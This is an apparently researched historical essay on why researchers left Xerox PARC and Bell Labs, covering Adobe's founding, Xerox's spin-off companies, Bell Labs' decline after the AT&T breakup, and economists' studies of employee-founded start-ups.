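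Charles Simonyi joined Microsoft in 1981 and by 1985 managed its application development. He had helped write Bravo, and Chesbrough and Rosenbloom list forerunners of Microsoft Word among PARC's inventions. Tesler remembered that Word, like Bravo, started out full of modes. Simonyi's move fits the general explanation for the departures given by James Mitchell, who also left. Mitchell said the researchers "really wanted to have an impact on the world" and were frustrated to see Apple release a computer when PARC had better prototypes.

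Others wanted to sell a particular invention. Richard Shoup, who had built a system for painting pictures on a screen, left in 1979 to manufacture a second version, which he admitted contained no technological leaps. David Thornburg had designed a touch-sensitive tablet that Xerox did not bother to patent. He asked for the rights, eventually got them, left in 1981 and later co-founded a company to make the tablet for home computers. Kay began a sabbatical in March 1980 and never came back. He became chief scientist at Atari and then a fellow at Apple. By 1985 Lynn Conway, who had helped develop a simpler way of designing chips, was a professor at the University of Michigan.

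IEEE Spectrum interviewed many of these people within a few years of their leaving, before most of them were famous, so their accounts are better evidence than the usual founder's memoir. Some said they were frustrated with Xerox. Others gave more ordinary reasons, such as the end of a decade or having outgrown the laboratory.

The timing of the departures suggests that opportunities outside Xerox mattered too. Managers had been turning down the laser printer since 1972 and rejected the Alto III in 1976, but few researchers left during the 1970s. Until late in that decade, they had hardly anywhere else to continue this kind of work. Once they could join personal computer companies or find investors to fund new ones, researchers who had put up with Xerox for years left quickly.

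### Interpress, PostScript and the founding of Adobe

Geschke started a new laboratory for printing and graphics at PARC in 1978 and hired Warnock as its chief scientist. The Star's developers soon came to them for help because they were within about a year of shipping their computer and had no way to print from it.

A laser printer builds a page from tiny dots. At 300 dots to the inch, a sheet of American letter paper is 2,550 dots wide and 3,300 high, or about 8.4 million dots, which take up roughly a megabyte. Working out every dot on the computer and sending them all to the printer was slow, and the result suited only printers with the same dot spacing. With a page description language, the computer instead sends instructions, such as to put a certain letter at a certain place and size, or to draw a curve and fill it with grey. A processor inside the printer then works out the dots, so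 the same file can go to a cheap office printer or to a typesetting machine with much finer dots.

Interpress was PARC's language of this kind. Geschke put together a group that included Warnock, Lampson and Robert Sproull, who had designed an earlier Xerox system called Press. They lived in different parts of the country and did nearly all the work by email. Xerox's managers liked the result and made it the company's printing standard.

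Geschke assumed that a standard should be publicized, so he flew to headquarters in Connecticut to ask for a marketing budget. People there told him that Xerox never discussed its technology before it had a product ready to ship. When he asked how long that would be, they said seven years, as he told the Computer History Museum. Geschke replied that this was two to four generations in the computer industry, and that somebody else would have the whole market by then. They said they were sorry, but that was how Xerox worked.

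Geschke and Warnock also wanted Xerox to open Interpress to other manufacturers, as it was doing with Ethernet. Robert Adams, who ran the printing division, could not see how the company would make money if it gave the technology away. They argued for more than a year. Geschke later complained to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that Xerox wanted an industry standard but also "wanted to control everything at the same time".

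In the Computer History Museum's *Adobe Systems* (2002), a talk by the company's two founders, Geschke described how he and Warnock decided to leave PARC. Warnock walked into Geschke's office, shut the door, which people at PARC rarely did, and said that they could grow old and frustrated there or find a way to get their ideas into the world. Warnock then bought his own plane ticket to Utah to see his former thesis adviser, who told him to start a company and introduced him to the investor William Hambrecht. The founders say they started Adobe in December 1982, though Chesbrough and Rosenbloom put their departure from PARC in 1983.

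Geschke gave his reasons several times, always long after Adobe had succeeded, and he may have made the story of the seven years neater. But his accounts agree with one another and with what Xerox did, which was to keep Interpress for its own machines. The founders wanted to sell what they had already made, and nothing in his accounts suggests that they wanted more freedom to do research.

They wrote a new language, PostScript, which differed from what Xerox had in two ways that customers could see. Xerox's printers stored each letter as a pattern of dots, with a separate pattern for each of about ten sizes. PostScript stored the outline of each letter as mathematical curves, which the printer could enlarge, stretch or rotate. Any printer manufacturer could also buy a licence to use PostScript.

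Letters drawn from outlines could look ragged on a 300-dot-per-inch printer. An upright stroke that should be three and a half dots wide would print three dots wide in some places and four in others, depending on where it fell on the page. Designers had dealt with this by choosing the dots by hand for every letter at every size. Warnock instead shifted the outline slightly before filling it in, so that its strokes lined up with the rows and columns of dots. Adobe did not patent the idea because it was so simple that a patent would have shown competitors how to get around it. The company kept it secret until 1989.

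PostScript was also a full programming language, so a file could contain procedures as well as a list of things to draw. When Adobe began to work with Apple, whose Macintosh described graphics differently, Adobe could therefore write a PostScript program that ran inside the printer and translated Apple's commands. Adobe published the definition of the language but not its own implementation. Geschke said that someone later counted 70 developers trying to imitate it, and that none succeeded.

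Sources disagree on whether Adobe's founders took PostScript from Xerox. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom write that its technology came from Interpress. Warnock told the Computer History Museum that the two had nothing in common except the people who made them. He said PostScript grew out of JaM, a language he and Martin Newell had built at PARC from earlier work at Evans & Sutherland, a graphics company in Utah. By his account, Xerox's lawyers objected that JaM belonged to Xerox, but dropped the subject when he told them that someone from PARC had already taught it in a course at Stanford and that Adobe had a licence from Evans & Sutherland.

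Warnock had good reason to play down what Adobe owed to Xerox, but his claim about the Utah licence is specific, and it would explain why Xerox dropped the matter. Warnock and Geschke had also spent years at Xerox's expense learning what a page description language needed, and Geschke said that Press, Interpress and PostScript had essentially the same goals. The founders probably left Xerox with an understanding of the problem and a good idea of how to solve it, and relied on the Utah licence for the language itself.

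Their first plans for selling it were poor. They considered opening print shops, then building complete publishing systems with their own computers and printers, which was close to Xerox's own approach. Gordon Bell, the leading engineer at DEC, advised them not to build the whole system. Jobs told them he wanted only their software, not their hardware. They refused at first, and they rejected his $5 million offer for the company because they had only just left Xerox. In late 1983 they agreed to license PostScript to Apple, which invested $2.5 million.

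Apple released the LaserWriter printer in January 1985, two years after Adobe's founding, with a more powerful computer inside it than the Macintosh had. Comparing this with Xerox's seven years is a little unfair because Apple and the Japanese company Canon supplied the machine, but Adobe, unlike Xerox's researchers, was free to use those suppliers.

### Robert Taylor and the move to Digital Equipment

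Taylor left in 1983 for a different reason. He had run PARC's computer science laboratory for years and believed that researchers should decide what to work on. His superior, William Spencer, wanted to close the gap between PARC's research and Xerox's product development. The two aims conflicted, and Spencer forced Taylor out. Thacker, Lampson and others followed him to DEC, where Taylor became director of a new Systems Research Center.

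This is the closest PARC came to the common story. A manager wanted research to serve products more directly, and the chief defender of open-ended research lost the dispute. He and his colleagues then left for another corporate laboratory instead of founding a company.

It is not a perfect fit. Taylor had nothing against making things that worked. Under him the laboratory built the Dorado, a machine ten times as powerful as the Alto, after Xerox's development staff declined to. His colleagues may also have left out of loyalty. Severo Ornstein, who worked on the Dorado, remembered that Taylor never directly pressured anyone and let the staff work out for themselves what they had to do. People might well follow a manager like that, whatever the quarrel was about. Taylor's staff left because they had lost the manager they wanted, whereas Shockley's staff had left after asking for a new manager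 and not getting one.

PARC continued its research after he left. In 1985 it had about 350 staff and was designing a new personal computer and its chips. It had also brought its scattered work on artificial intelligence into one laboratory. Some of those who left thought the departures had made room for new people. Hardly anyone had resigned in the 1970s, so PARC had been able to hire few people with fresh ideas.

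### Thirty-five companies from Xerox's laboratories

Henry Chesbrough, a management scholar, tried to find every company that had come out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998, and counted 35. To qualify, a company had to use technology that a Xerox centre had worked on for at least a year, employ at least one researcher who had left Xerox with that technology, and be a new legal entity. It did not need Xerox's approval, so the 35 include both spin-outs, such as Adobe, and corporate spin-offs. The count does not cover the moves of Tesler, Simonyi and Taylor, who joined existing companies.

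Xerox's policy went through four stages. At first it let people leave and did little more than grant a licence, as with Metcalfe. In the early 1980s, when Japanese competitors were taking much of its copier business, it began making arrangements case by case. In 1984 Xerox and the laser company Spectra-Physics jointly funded Spectra Diode Laboratories to sell PARC's semiconductor lasers. The founders of SynOptics, a networking company, left in 1985 with much of their laboratory equipment, on the understanding that they would pay for some of it later.

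By 1990 Xerox had its own venture capital fund, Xerox Technology Ventures. One of the partners was Robert Adams, who had refused to open up Interpress. An outside estimate put Xerox's return at $219 million after the partners had taken their share, and Adams claimed $300 million. Xerox nevertheless closed the fund after about six years. In the last stage, managers kept the new companies that suited Xerox's strategy and let the others go.

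*The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) compares how the 35 spin-offs were governed with their later financial performance. Companies with a larger share of venture capital investors on their boards did better, while those with a Xerox insider as chief executive or a larger initial Xerox stake did worse. Based on interviews with the people involved, Chesbrough blames the way Xerox managed the companies rather than its shareholding in itself. Xerox's management kept them looking for customers close to its existing business, while outside investors encouraged a wider search.

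That explanation is plausible, but 35 companies is a small sample, and investors do not choose at random. Venture capitalists may have joined the boards of companies that already looked likely to succeed, leaving Xerox to put its own people in charge of the rest. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

The individual histories partly support Chesbrough. LiveWorks, which Xerox formed in 1992 to sell an electronic whiteboard, recruited a Xerox technologist as its manager and tried to use Xerox's sales force. LiveWorks's revenue peaked at just over $14 million, and it closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions. SynOptics had planned to install networks of fibre-optic cable with its own service staff. Its founders changed the business completely after discovering that they could run Ethernet at high speed over copper wires that customers had already installed for IBM's networks.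 Xerox would have had little reason to sell a product whose main use was to speed up IBM's equipment.

Founders who left Xerox were free to change its business model, but not all of them did. David Liddle and Donald Massaro left in 1982 to found Metaphor, which made software for searching company databases. Metaphor was independent of Xerox and backed by venture capital, but it still sold complete systems, with its own hardware and sales force. In 1991 IBM bought it for less than investors had put in. Warnock said that "Metaphor took the Xerox business model with them." Liddle replied that in 1982 there were no standards to build on, so everyone had to make the whole system. Adobe's founders began with much the same plan at about the same time, but Bell and Jobs talked them out of it.

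Documentum, by contrast, did well under Xerox's protection. Xerox's venture fund invited two outsiders, Howard Shao and John Newton, to spend six months at PARC looking for something to sell. They chose software for managing large numbers of documents. Because PARC's version ran only on Xerox's special hardware, they threw away all the code and rewrote it for the computers customers already had. Xerox's sales force sold the software successfully. When Documentum's shares began trading in 1996, the company was worth $323 million, and Xerox owned more than 30 per cent, a stake of about $100 million.

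### Did Xerox "fumble the future"?

The popular story of PARC takes its name from *Fumbling the Future*, a 1988 book by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander. In the usual version, which the management magazine strategy+business repeats, Xerox decided it was a copier company and so abandoned the Alto. Economists use the term "Xerox view" for the idea that people found firms because a large employer will not fund their ideas, and Xerox is their standard example.

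The story leaves out the laser printer. Xerox's version printed two pages a second and suited a company that knew how to lease, service and supply big machines. It became a large and profitable business. IEEE Spectrum concluded that by 1985 the printer's profits alone had repaid, with interest, everything Xerox spent on PARC in its first ten years.

Xerox shared some of PARC's technology deliberately. It licensed Ethernet, showed PARC's work to Apple because it owned part of Apple, and from the 1980s had a policy for new companies, though it kept changing that policy. Its managers also tried to sell PARC's computers, but they used a method that had worked for copiers and charged a price that few customers would pay.

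Xerox still missed out on a lot of money. In June 2000 investors valued 3Com at about $17 billion and Adobe at more than $15 billion, while Xerox was worth about $13 billion. Those valuations date from just after the peak of the dot-com boom, so they overstate what the younger companies were worth. If Xerox had taken a 10% stake in each at the start, and later share issues had not diluted it, the two stakes would have been worth about $3.2 billion, or a quarter of Xerox's own value.

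Xerox could have owned these shares without running either business, which it would probably have done badly. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom doubt that anything like 3Com's business could have developed inside Xerox, and they think Adams may have been right that Xerox had no way to profit from an open printing standard. They think the technology became so valuable partly because it left Xerox. Xerox's clearest mistake was to let Metcalfe, Geschke and Warnock go without asking for a share in the companies they were about to start. But in 1979 there was hardly a market for personal computers, and nobody could have known which of the 35 companies would matter.

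Xerox later opened PARC to outside customers. In Xerox's *PARC*, the centre's chief executive describes ten years of developing technology with other companies, which can sell the results in fields Xerox does not want for itself.

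## 1984 to 2008: Bell Labs after the breakup of the telephone monopoly

Most of the scientists who left Bell Labs wanted to continue their research, whereas most of the best-known people who left Xerox PARC wanted to sell what they had invented. The telephone monopoly was broken up on 1 January 1984, and the main movement of researchers that year was to a new sister laboratory. Bell Labs turned toward products in 1990, and its deepest cuts came after 2000, when the telephone industry ran short of money. These dates do not fit the common story that the breakup forced the laboratory to turn toward products and its scientists left as a result, even though the scientists' motives seem to fit it.

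### How telephone bills paid for research

In the 1970s AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85 per cent of local telephone service in the United States. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made most of the equipment, and Bell Labs did research and development for the whole system. AT&T received 2.5 per cent of all phone bills for central services, and part of that money paid for research, according to *Research at Bell* (1984), the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy's notes from a seminar with managers from both halves of the divided laboratory.

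State regulators approved this charge, as the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) explains. In the American Institute of Physics' *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991), John Rowell, a former Bell Labs physicist, called it a tax on telephone bills. He said the money was predictable and that, because it passed through AT&T first, the local companies that collected it could not tell the scientists what to do. Regulators also guaranteed AT&T a return on its investment. In a comment printed in Noll's *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication* (2003), Robert Calderbank of AT&T Labs pointed out that the more AT&T invested, the more it earned.

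The monopoly limited AT&T's use of the laboratory's inventions. The 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of other industries, so the company gave away or cheaply licensed many inventions it could not use. It was also slow to adopt some that were useful to its own business. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they thought people would make fewer calls if their calls might be recorded.

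The Department of Justice sued AT&T in 1974 for using its control of local lines to shut out competitors in long-distance calls and equipment. AT&T settled in January 1982. It agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven independent regional ones, but kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The regional companies stopped paying for Bell Labs, so AT&T charged the research to its remaining businesses, which now had to compete for customers. The Bell companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58 per cent by 1986.

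### Dividing the staff between Bell Labs and Bellcore

The seven regional companies still needed engineers and jointly set up Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. Bell Labs had more than 25,000 employees in 1982, according to Communications News' *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much* (1983). About 4,000 moved to American Bell, another AT&T subsidiary, and 3,000 more were due to move to Bellcore. That leaves about 18,000, the figure given in April 1984 by Arno Penzias, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who ran research at Bell Labs. Transfers therefore account for nearly all of the fall in staff.

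Most of these people worked in development. Bellcore's applied research department started with about 350 people from Bell Labs and planned to have 480 by the end of 1985, the American Institute of Physics reported in May 1984. Alan Chynoweth, who ran the department, said that about half of those it tried to recruit agreed to come, and that promotions helped. *Telcordia Technologies Inc*, a history of Bellcore under its later name, says that the people who moved were volunteers, despite rumours that Bell Labs had sent those it did not want. It quotes the Bellcore executive Irwin Dorros calling them "pioneering types". Dorros had an interest in saying so, but Chynoweth's figure also suggests that people had a choice.

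Bellcore was closer to a corporate spin-off than a spin-out, since telephone companies created it and its researchers did not leave to found it. The researchers immediately lost some of their old protection. Each regional company paid a seventh of their department's $72 million budget and had a seat on a council that voted on the size of each research project. The owners later began to compete with one another and became less willing to share a laboratory. They put Bellcore up for sale in April 1995, when many senior researchers had already been leaving quietly for several years, according to Hoke's *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale*. Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor with many government customers, bought it. Bellcore had about 5,600 employees at the time, according to Lightwave's *New owner to unleash Bellcore expertise*.

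### Research from 1984 to 1990

People who were at Bell Labs in the 1980s mostly reported that little had changed. In *Bell system R&D activities*, Noll (1987) found that the breakup had caused no major change in staffing or funding, though he worried that AT&T would become more secretive and its funding less stable. In *Inside Bell Labs*, Begley (1988) reported that researchers had "never felt freer". AT&T was still paying one scientist to study ants in Brazil and another, Anthony Tyson, to photograph distant galaxies. But some laboratory heads and a prominent former manager told Begley that they saw major changes, perhaps because they, unlike the researchers, dealt with the budget.

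Norman Wilson, who joined the computing group in 1984, gave a similar account in *AT&T Research* (2020), a message to a mailing list on Unix history. He recalled good morale and managers who stayed out of the way when he arrived, and dated the decline to about 1990. He was replying to a former colleague, John Linderman, who had called the loss of people to Bellcore "a big hurt".

In 1991 the research area still had about 1,200 scientists, the same number as in 1984. That is a little surprising after the transfers to Bellcore. Bell Labs may have quickly replaced the people who left, or the losses may have been too small to show in a round figure. The whole laboratory's budget had risen from $1.6 billion in 1981 to about $2.9 billion, and research still received about a tenth of it. Consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same period, so the budget grew much less in real terms.

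Some well-known scientists left in these years. The Nobel Prize-winning theorist Philip Anderson went to Princeton, and Daniel Murnick went to Rutgers in 1988. Bell Labs had always lost a few people to universities, and these departures do not amount to an exodus.

The best quantitative study of the breakup tracks patents rather than people. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup. The estimate combines the patent counts of IBM (49 per cent), Kodak (40 per cent) and General Electric (11 per cent), weighted to best match Bell's record up to 1981. From 1982 to 1990, the companies that came out of the Bell System filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a shortfall equal to 24 per cent of Bell's earlier average of about 450.

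A similar comparison, using a different mix of companies, covered patents in the top tenth of their field and year by later citations. Bell's successors filed about 16 more of these a year than predicted, an increase of 37 per cent on the earlier average. US patenting in the technologies where Bell had been active rose by 19 per cent relative to similar technologies, and other companies accounted for the increase.

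This is good evidence that the breakup did not quickly ruin Bell's inventive work, but weaker evidence of where the inventors worked. The study counts Bellcore and the regional companies as part of Bell, so a scientist who moved from Bell Labs to Bellcore would not appear as a loss. Patents are also a poor measure of basic physics, and the figures stop in 1990, just as conditions for the physicists began to change.

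### The reorganisation of 1990

In July 1990 Penzias told the assembled research staff that the era of university-style research was over. He wanted to reverse a trend that had begun in the 1960s and bring back the conditions that had produced the transistor. AT&T had reorganised into separate business units the year before, and researchers now had to think of these units as their customers. Each of the 15 laboratory directors became the contact for one unit.

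Managers also planned to move money from physics to software. Over about five years, they intended to reduce the physical sciences' share of research from 60 to 40 per cent, which meant cutting the physics budget and staff by 15 to 20 per cent. Five laboratories, two for fundamental research and three mainly for semiconductors other than silicon, became three, one of them devoted to silicon. This was a turn toward products, even though the total number of researchers had not fallen.

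Remarks by Kumar Patel, who ran materials research, suggest that the change was gradual. In 1984 he said that anyone who could see the laboratory becoming more applied was better than he was at measuring second and third derivatives. In 1991 he told the American Institute of Physics, "I can measure a derivative now", and said that the days when any good science was acceptable were probably gone.

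Critics worried that managers would no longer support work like Linn Mollenauer's. Mollenauer had spent about a decade working on solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel through a glass fibre. Ordinary pulses spread out, so undersea cables had equipment every 80 to 100 kilometres that turned the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and turned it back. Then researchers in Britain invented an amplifier that strengthened the light directly but didn't clean up the pulses, so it became important for them to keep their shape. Mollenauer had already sent solitons 4,000 and then 6,000 kilometres, and AT&T's developers became very interested in his work, which had seemed remote from any application.

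Defenders of the reorganisation also had some evidence. The laboratory that did the most basic physics grew by about half, to 120 researchers, because it absorbed groups from elsewhere. Tyson continued to photograph galaxies. Peter Littlewood, a theoretical physicist, called the reorganisation a "damp squib".

Many researchers nevertheless talked about leaving, and the University of Illinois received a flood of applications from Bell Labs. In 1991 few people expected a mass departure, because universities and companies had few openings. But MIT Technology Review reported in 1998 that scores of veteran researchers had left in the early 1990s. So many went to the University of California, Santa Barbara that their former colleagues called it Bell Labs West. Managers had turned the laboratory toward products, morale had fallen, and scientists had moved to places where they could continue their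 research, which fits the common story about departures from corporate labs fairly well.

### Lucent and the recovery of the late 1990s

In September 1995 AT&T announced that it would split into three companies. The equipment business became Lucent Technologies in 1996 and took most of Bell Labs, including the name. About a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T in a new laboratory, AT&T Labs. Lucent kept most of the physicists, chemists and materials scientists, while AT&T competed for the computer scientists and mathematicians. The librarians went to AT&T, although the libraries stayed with Lucent, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004).

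Reports of this split give very different sizes for Bell Labs. The Los Angeles Times' *Restructuring Won't Affect Role of Research and Development Arm* (1995) reported 6,500 scientists, about 1,500 of them in basic research. The 1,500 were probably the whole research staff, many of whom did applied work. Three years later, MIT Technology Review reported 24,000 employees, including everyone in product development, and about 1,300 in research.

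The magazine argued that Bell Labs had made a remarkable recovery. Lucent had put its headquarters inside the laboratory, and its shares had risen by 430 per cent since April 1996. Since the early 1990s, about half the researchers had worked with the business units on joint projects with fixed milestones. But in the physical research laboratory, with about 140 researchers, nearly half the work was aimed more than 20 years ahead. Alan Gelperin studied how slugs remember smells, and used what he knew about neural networks to help build an electronic nose that could tell broccoli from lettuce at a supermarket checkout.

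The recovery was probably real. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001), a much gloomier article, also reports that research in the physical sciences made a comeback after 1996. MIT Technology Review's other main evidence is that Bell Labs led the world in citations to important physical science papers from 1990 to 1997, with nearly 19,000 against IBM's 13,020. This evidence is weaker because most of that period came before Lucent existed, and some of the papers' authors had presumably left.

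### The crash and the cuts at Lucent

Lucent's shares began to collapse in early 2000, when telephone companies that had borrowed heavily to build networks stopped buying equipment. By October 2001 Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999. About 60 people worked in basic research in the physical sciences, down from about 110 a few years earlier and 300 to 400 in the late 1970s.

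Some of the missing 600 had moved to other companies with parts of Lucent's business, rather than resigning or losing their jobs. Lucent was separating its components business into a new company, Agere, which had taken 275 Bell Labs scientists. Lucent had also sold its fibre-optics business, and the physicist Philip Platzman said another 50 people had gone with it. If the research count had included all 325, they would make up more than half the loss. Agere soon laid off about a third of its workforce, including many of the 275, so some scientists lost their jobs without having decided to leave Bell Labs.

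Physics Today noted that those who stayed were more pessimistic when they spoke without a press officer in the room. Federico Capasso, the head of physical research and one of the managers quoted by name, said in 2001 that Bell Labs was still the world's strongest industrial laboratory. He moved to Harvard in 2003.

The French company Alcatel took over Lucent in December 2006. Feder (2008) reports in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* that the merged company disbanded materials science research and a silicon workshop in 2008, and that only a few scientists were still doing basic physics. Richard Slusher, who had spent 41 years there, said that researchers were told to do good physics for the first 30, then to see whether they could help the company, and finally to work on something that would attract outside funding. Bell Labs' head of research replied that about 20 per cent of its 850 staff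 still did undirected research, though in other fields.

The head counts are easy to misread because they cover different groups:

| Year | All staff of Bell Labs | Researchers | Physical scientists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | | | 300 to 400 | Physics Today |
| 1982 | over 25,000 | | | Communications News |
| 1984 | about 18,000 | | | MIT Research Program on Communications Policy |
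| 1991 | | about 1,200 | | American Institute of Physics |
| 1998 | about 24,000 | about 1,300 | | MIT Technology Review |
| 2001 | | about 600 | about 60 | Physics Today |
| 2008 | 850 | | a few in basic physics | Feder |

Comparing the 24,000 employees of 1998 with the 850 of 2008 overstates how much Bell Labs shrank, because the earlier figure includes product developers across Lucent, and by 2008 the name must have covered a much smaller unit. The number of physical scientists also depends on the definition. Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007) counted about 100, more than the figure for 2001, but that figure included only those doing basic research.

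### Layoffs and resignations at AT&T Labs

AT&T Labs had a shorter life as a research centre. In the late 1990s about 80 per cent of its research had a time horizon of eight to ten years, and researchers compared it to a great university without exams to mark or grants to chase. AT&T then lost heavily on cable television and wireless businesses. In January 2002 it laid off about 200 scientists, nearly half of the core research staff. AT&T's spending on research at the lab fell from almost $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004, according to the National Research Council.

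Many of the scientists AT&T had kept then resigned. They complained to The Star-Ledger about shorter projects, limits on publishing and the loss of colleagues. Lorrie Cranor, an expert on internet privacy, had to pay her own way to present a paper at a conference. Avi Rubin, a computer security researcher, had trouble getting permission to publish a paper and decided to leave when a colleague lost his job. Peter Shor, who had shown that a quantum computer could break widely used codes, left because he felt isolated after so many others had gone.

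The layoffs and the later resignations were separate decisions, but the layoffs helped to cause the resignations. Researchers value a laboratory partly for their colleagues, so when managers dismiss half the staff, they also make the laboratory worse for the half they wanted to keep. The company also turned toward products, and its spokesman said that projects now had to pay off within 18 to 24 months. But it was losing money and laying people off at the same time, so we cannot tell how many researchers would have left over the change of direction alone.

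### How far the breakup caused the decline

Tyson gave two different accounts of how the breakup affected Bell Labs. In 1998, while he worked there, he said conditions for discovery might be better than at any time since the 1950s. By 2007 he had moved to the University of California, Davis, and said the laboratory had been "going downhill continuously" since 1984. The later account is hard to reconcile with what people reported in the 1980s and with the recovery under Lucent.

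The retreat from research that Arora and colleagues describe also included companies that no court had broken up. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician and manager at Bell Labs, argued in a paper he circulated in 1995 that unfettered research no longer made sense for a company, because breakthroughs took too long to become profitable and so much science was available from elsewhere that a firm could do well with small improvements. Jon Gertner, a historian of the laboratory, summarises the paper in TIME's *Like Building Refrigerators*.

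The breakup still mattered because it made research depend on the profits of AT&T and later of Lucent. The laboratory could keep its scientists while those companies did well, but it had no other source of funding when they did badly. That would explain why the damage took years to appear. It also fits the National Research Council's view that competition reduced the industry's profit margins and, as a result, its long-term research.

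The kind of research later changed more than the number of researchers did. Michael Noll counted researchers at all the companies descended from the Bell System and found about 1,200 in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. In a personal comment in the 2003 workshop report, he wrote that over 90 per cent of the work had been basic research a few decades earlier, and that people now felt the share was 10 per cent or less. Those percentages are impressions, but people inside and outside the laboratories similarly told the National Research Council that 80 to 90 per cent of the research was now aimed at short-term innovation.

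### Where the researchers went

Most of the departing researchers whose destinations are known went to universities. Robert Dynes, head of the chemical physics laboratory, moved to the University of California, San Diego, around the time of the 1990 reorganisation. Slusher went to Georgia Tech after the cuts at Lucent. From AT&T Labs, Shor went to MIT, Cranor to Carnegie Mellon and Rubin to Johns Hopkins. The National Research Council says that researchers who made such moves were looking for more stable conditions.

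Others went to government laboratories and agencies. Charles Shank left to direct Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, and Daniel Chemla followed him there. Ronald Brachman, who worked on artificial intelligence, left AT&T Labs in 2002 for the Pentagon's research agency. Microsoft and Google hired some of his colleagues. Jim Reeds, one of those AT&T laid off, found work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation in Princeton.

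Very few of these people founded companies, although Shockley had left Bell Labs in the 1950s to start one. Alexander Fraser, who had persuaded AT&T to create its new laboratory, left it in 2002 and started a research firm. Rowell became president of Conductus, a superconductor company in California, after working at Bellcore. By mid-1998 Lucent had funded nine start-ups based on Bell Labs inventions, but those were corporate spin-offs.

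The kind of work they did probably explains most of this. Geschke and Warnock left PARC with a good idea of a product customers would buy, whereas a physicist who studied electron gases had nothing to sell. Venture capital funds usually last five to seven years, as the National Research Council points out, and basic research can take much longer to pay off. A university was a more realistic place to continue it. New Jersey, unlike California, also allowed non-compete agreements, which may have discouraged some people who did have a product in mind.

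Most of the known cases involve prominent scientists, because newspapers and physics magazines interview them. Bell Labs employed many more development engineers than researchers, and an engineer who left to start a small equipment company would have attracted much less notice than Shor did when he moved to MIT.

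## 2000 to 2026: What economists found about employees who leave to found firms

AT&T employees founded many more companies than the well-known departures from Bell Labs would suggest. Using a large database of founders, Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein (2005) counted 60 teams that left AT&T between 1986 and 1999 to start companies that raised venture capital. Only IBM lost more, with 70, according to their paper, *Entrepreneurial Spawning*. The 60 teams came from all of AT&T, not only its laboratories, and a company that big would lose many founders even if each employee was unlikely to leave. It is more useful to ask which employers produce more founders than their size would predict.

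### The Fairchild view and the Xerox view

Gompers and colleagues tested two explanations, which they named after companies. In the Fairchild view, people at young, entrepreneurial companies learn to found their own by watching colleagues who have done it. They also meet investors, suppliers and customers who are used to dealing with new firms. Those contacts matter because a supplier may not want to commit to a company that does not exist yet, and the company may not be able to start without suppliers. People who like risk may also choose to work at young firms, in which case the firms attract future founders without having to train them.

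On the Xerox view, people found companies because their large, bureaucratic employers will not fund their ideas. Senior managers may be unable to judge an idea outside their main business, or the idea may disrupt the company's organisation. Managers may also be right to refuse, since companies that expand into unrelated businesses have often done badly.

Unusually many founders should come from young companies in places like Silicon Valley if the Fairchild view is right, and from large companies with many lines of business if the Xerox view is right.

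The database covered 15,297 founders and early executives of 5,112 start-ups that raised venture capital between 1986 and 1999. About 45 per cent of those whose previous employer Gompers and colleagues could identify had come from a publicly traded company. The researchers then studied 1,370 public companies with at least one patent in computing, communications, drugs or medicine, the fields venture capitalists prefer. Of these companies, 515 had produced at least one start-up. The researchers used a regression to estimate how the number of start-ups a company produced varied with each of its features, holding the others constant.

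Companies headquartered in Silicon Valley produced about 38 per cent more start-ups, and those in Massachusetts about 24 per cent more, than similar companies outside these two main centres of venture capital. Companies that had once raised venture capital produced 23 per cent more than those that had not. Companies with a single line of business produced about 20 per cent more than diversified ones, the opposite of what the Xerox view predicts. Doubling both the assets and the patents of a computing company raised the expected number of start-ups by only about 35 per cent.

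The raw figures for public companies also show how misleading the totals can be:

| Employees at the company | Share of all employment | Share of start-ups | Start-ups a year per million employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0.1% | 0.4% | 32.7 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 7.8 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 4.7 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 59.5% | 54.6% | 4.1 |
| More than 100,000 | 33.8% | 37.4% | 4.9 |

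Companies with more than 10,000 employees produced 92 per cent of the start-ups, but they also employed 93 per cent of the people. Employees of the smallest companies were about seven times as likely to found a start-up as employees of the largest.

Gompers and colleagues conclude that both kinds of departure happen, but that the Fairchild view better explains why some companies produce more founders than others. They also tested whether Silicon Valley companies produce more founders simply because they work on technologies that venture capitalists like. If so, former employees' start-ups should use technology closely related to their old employer's. They compared each employer's patents with those typical of the start-up's industry. Start-ups from Silicon Valley and Massachusetts were less closely related to the old employer than start-ups from elsewhere, which counts against this explanation.

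It is less clear why young companies produce so many founders, because the regression cannot separate the effect of training from the tendency of risk-takers to join young firms. The location of the headquarters is also a crude measure of where employees worked. Xerox had its headquarters in Connecticut, so anyone who left PARC in Palo Alto counted as coming from outside Silicon Valley.

A bigger limitation is that the study compares employers and has no information about founders' motives. Gompers and colleagues left a survey of founders' reasons for future work. Several of Fairchild's founders and managers, for example, left partly out of frustration with a distant parent company, which seems close to the Xerox view. The same person can learn how to start a company from some colleagues and want to start one because of frustration with others.

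Gompers and colleagues also followed each company over time and found that fewer employees left to found start-ups when sales were growing fast by that company's own standards than when growth slowed. Layoffs do not seem to explain this, because the clearest difference was between fast and moderate growth rather than between moderate growth and decline. The effect was small, with the number of start-ups differing by less than 5 per cent between a fairly slow period and a fairly fast one.

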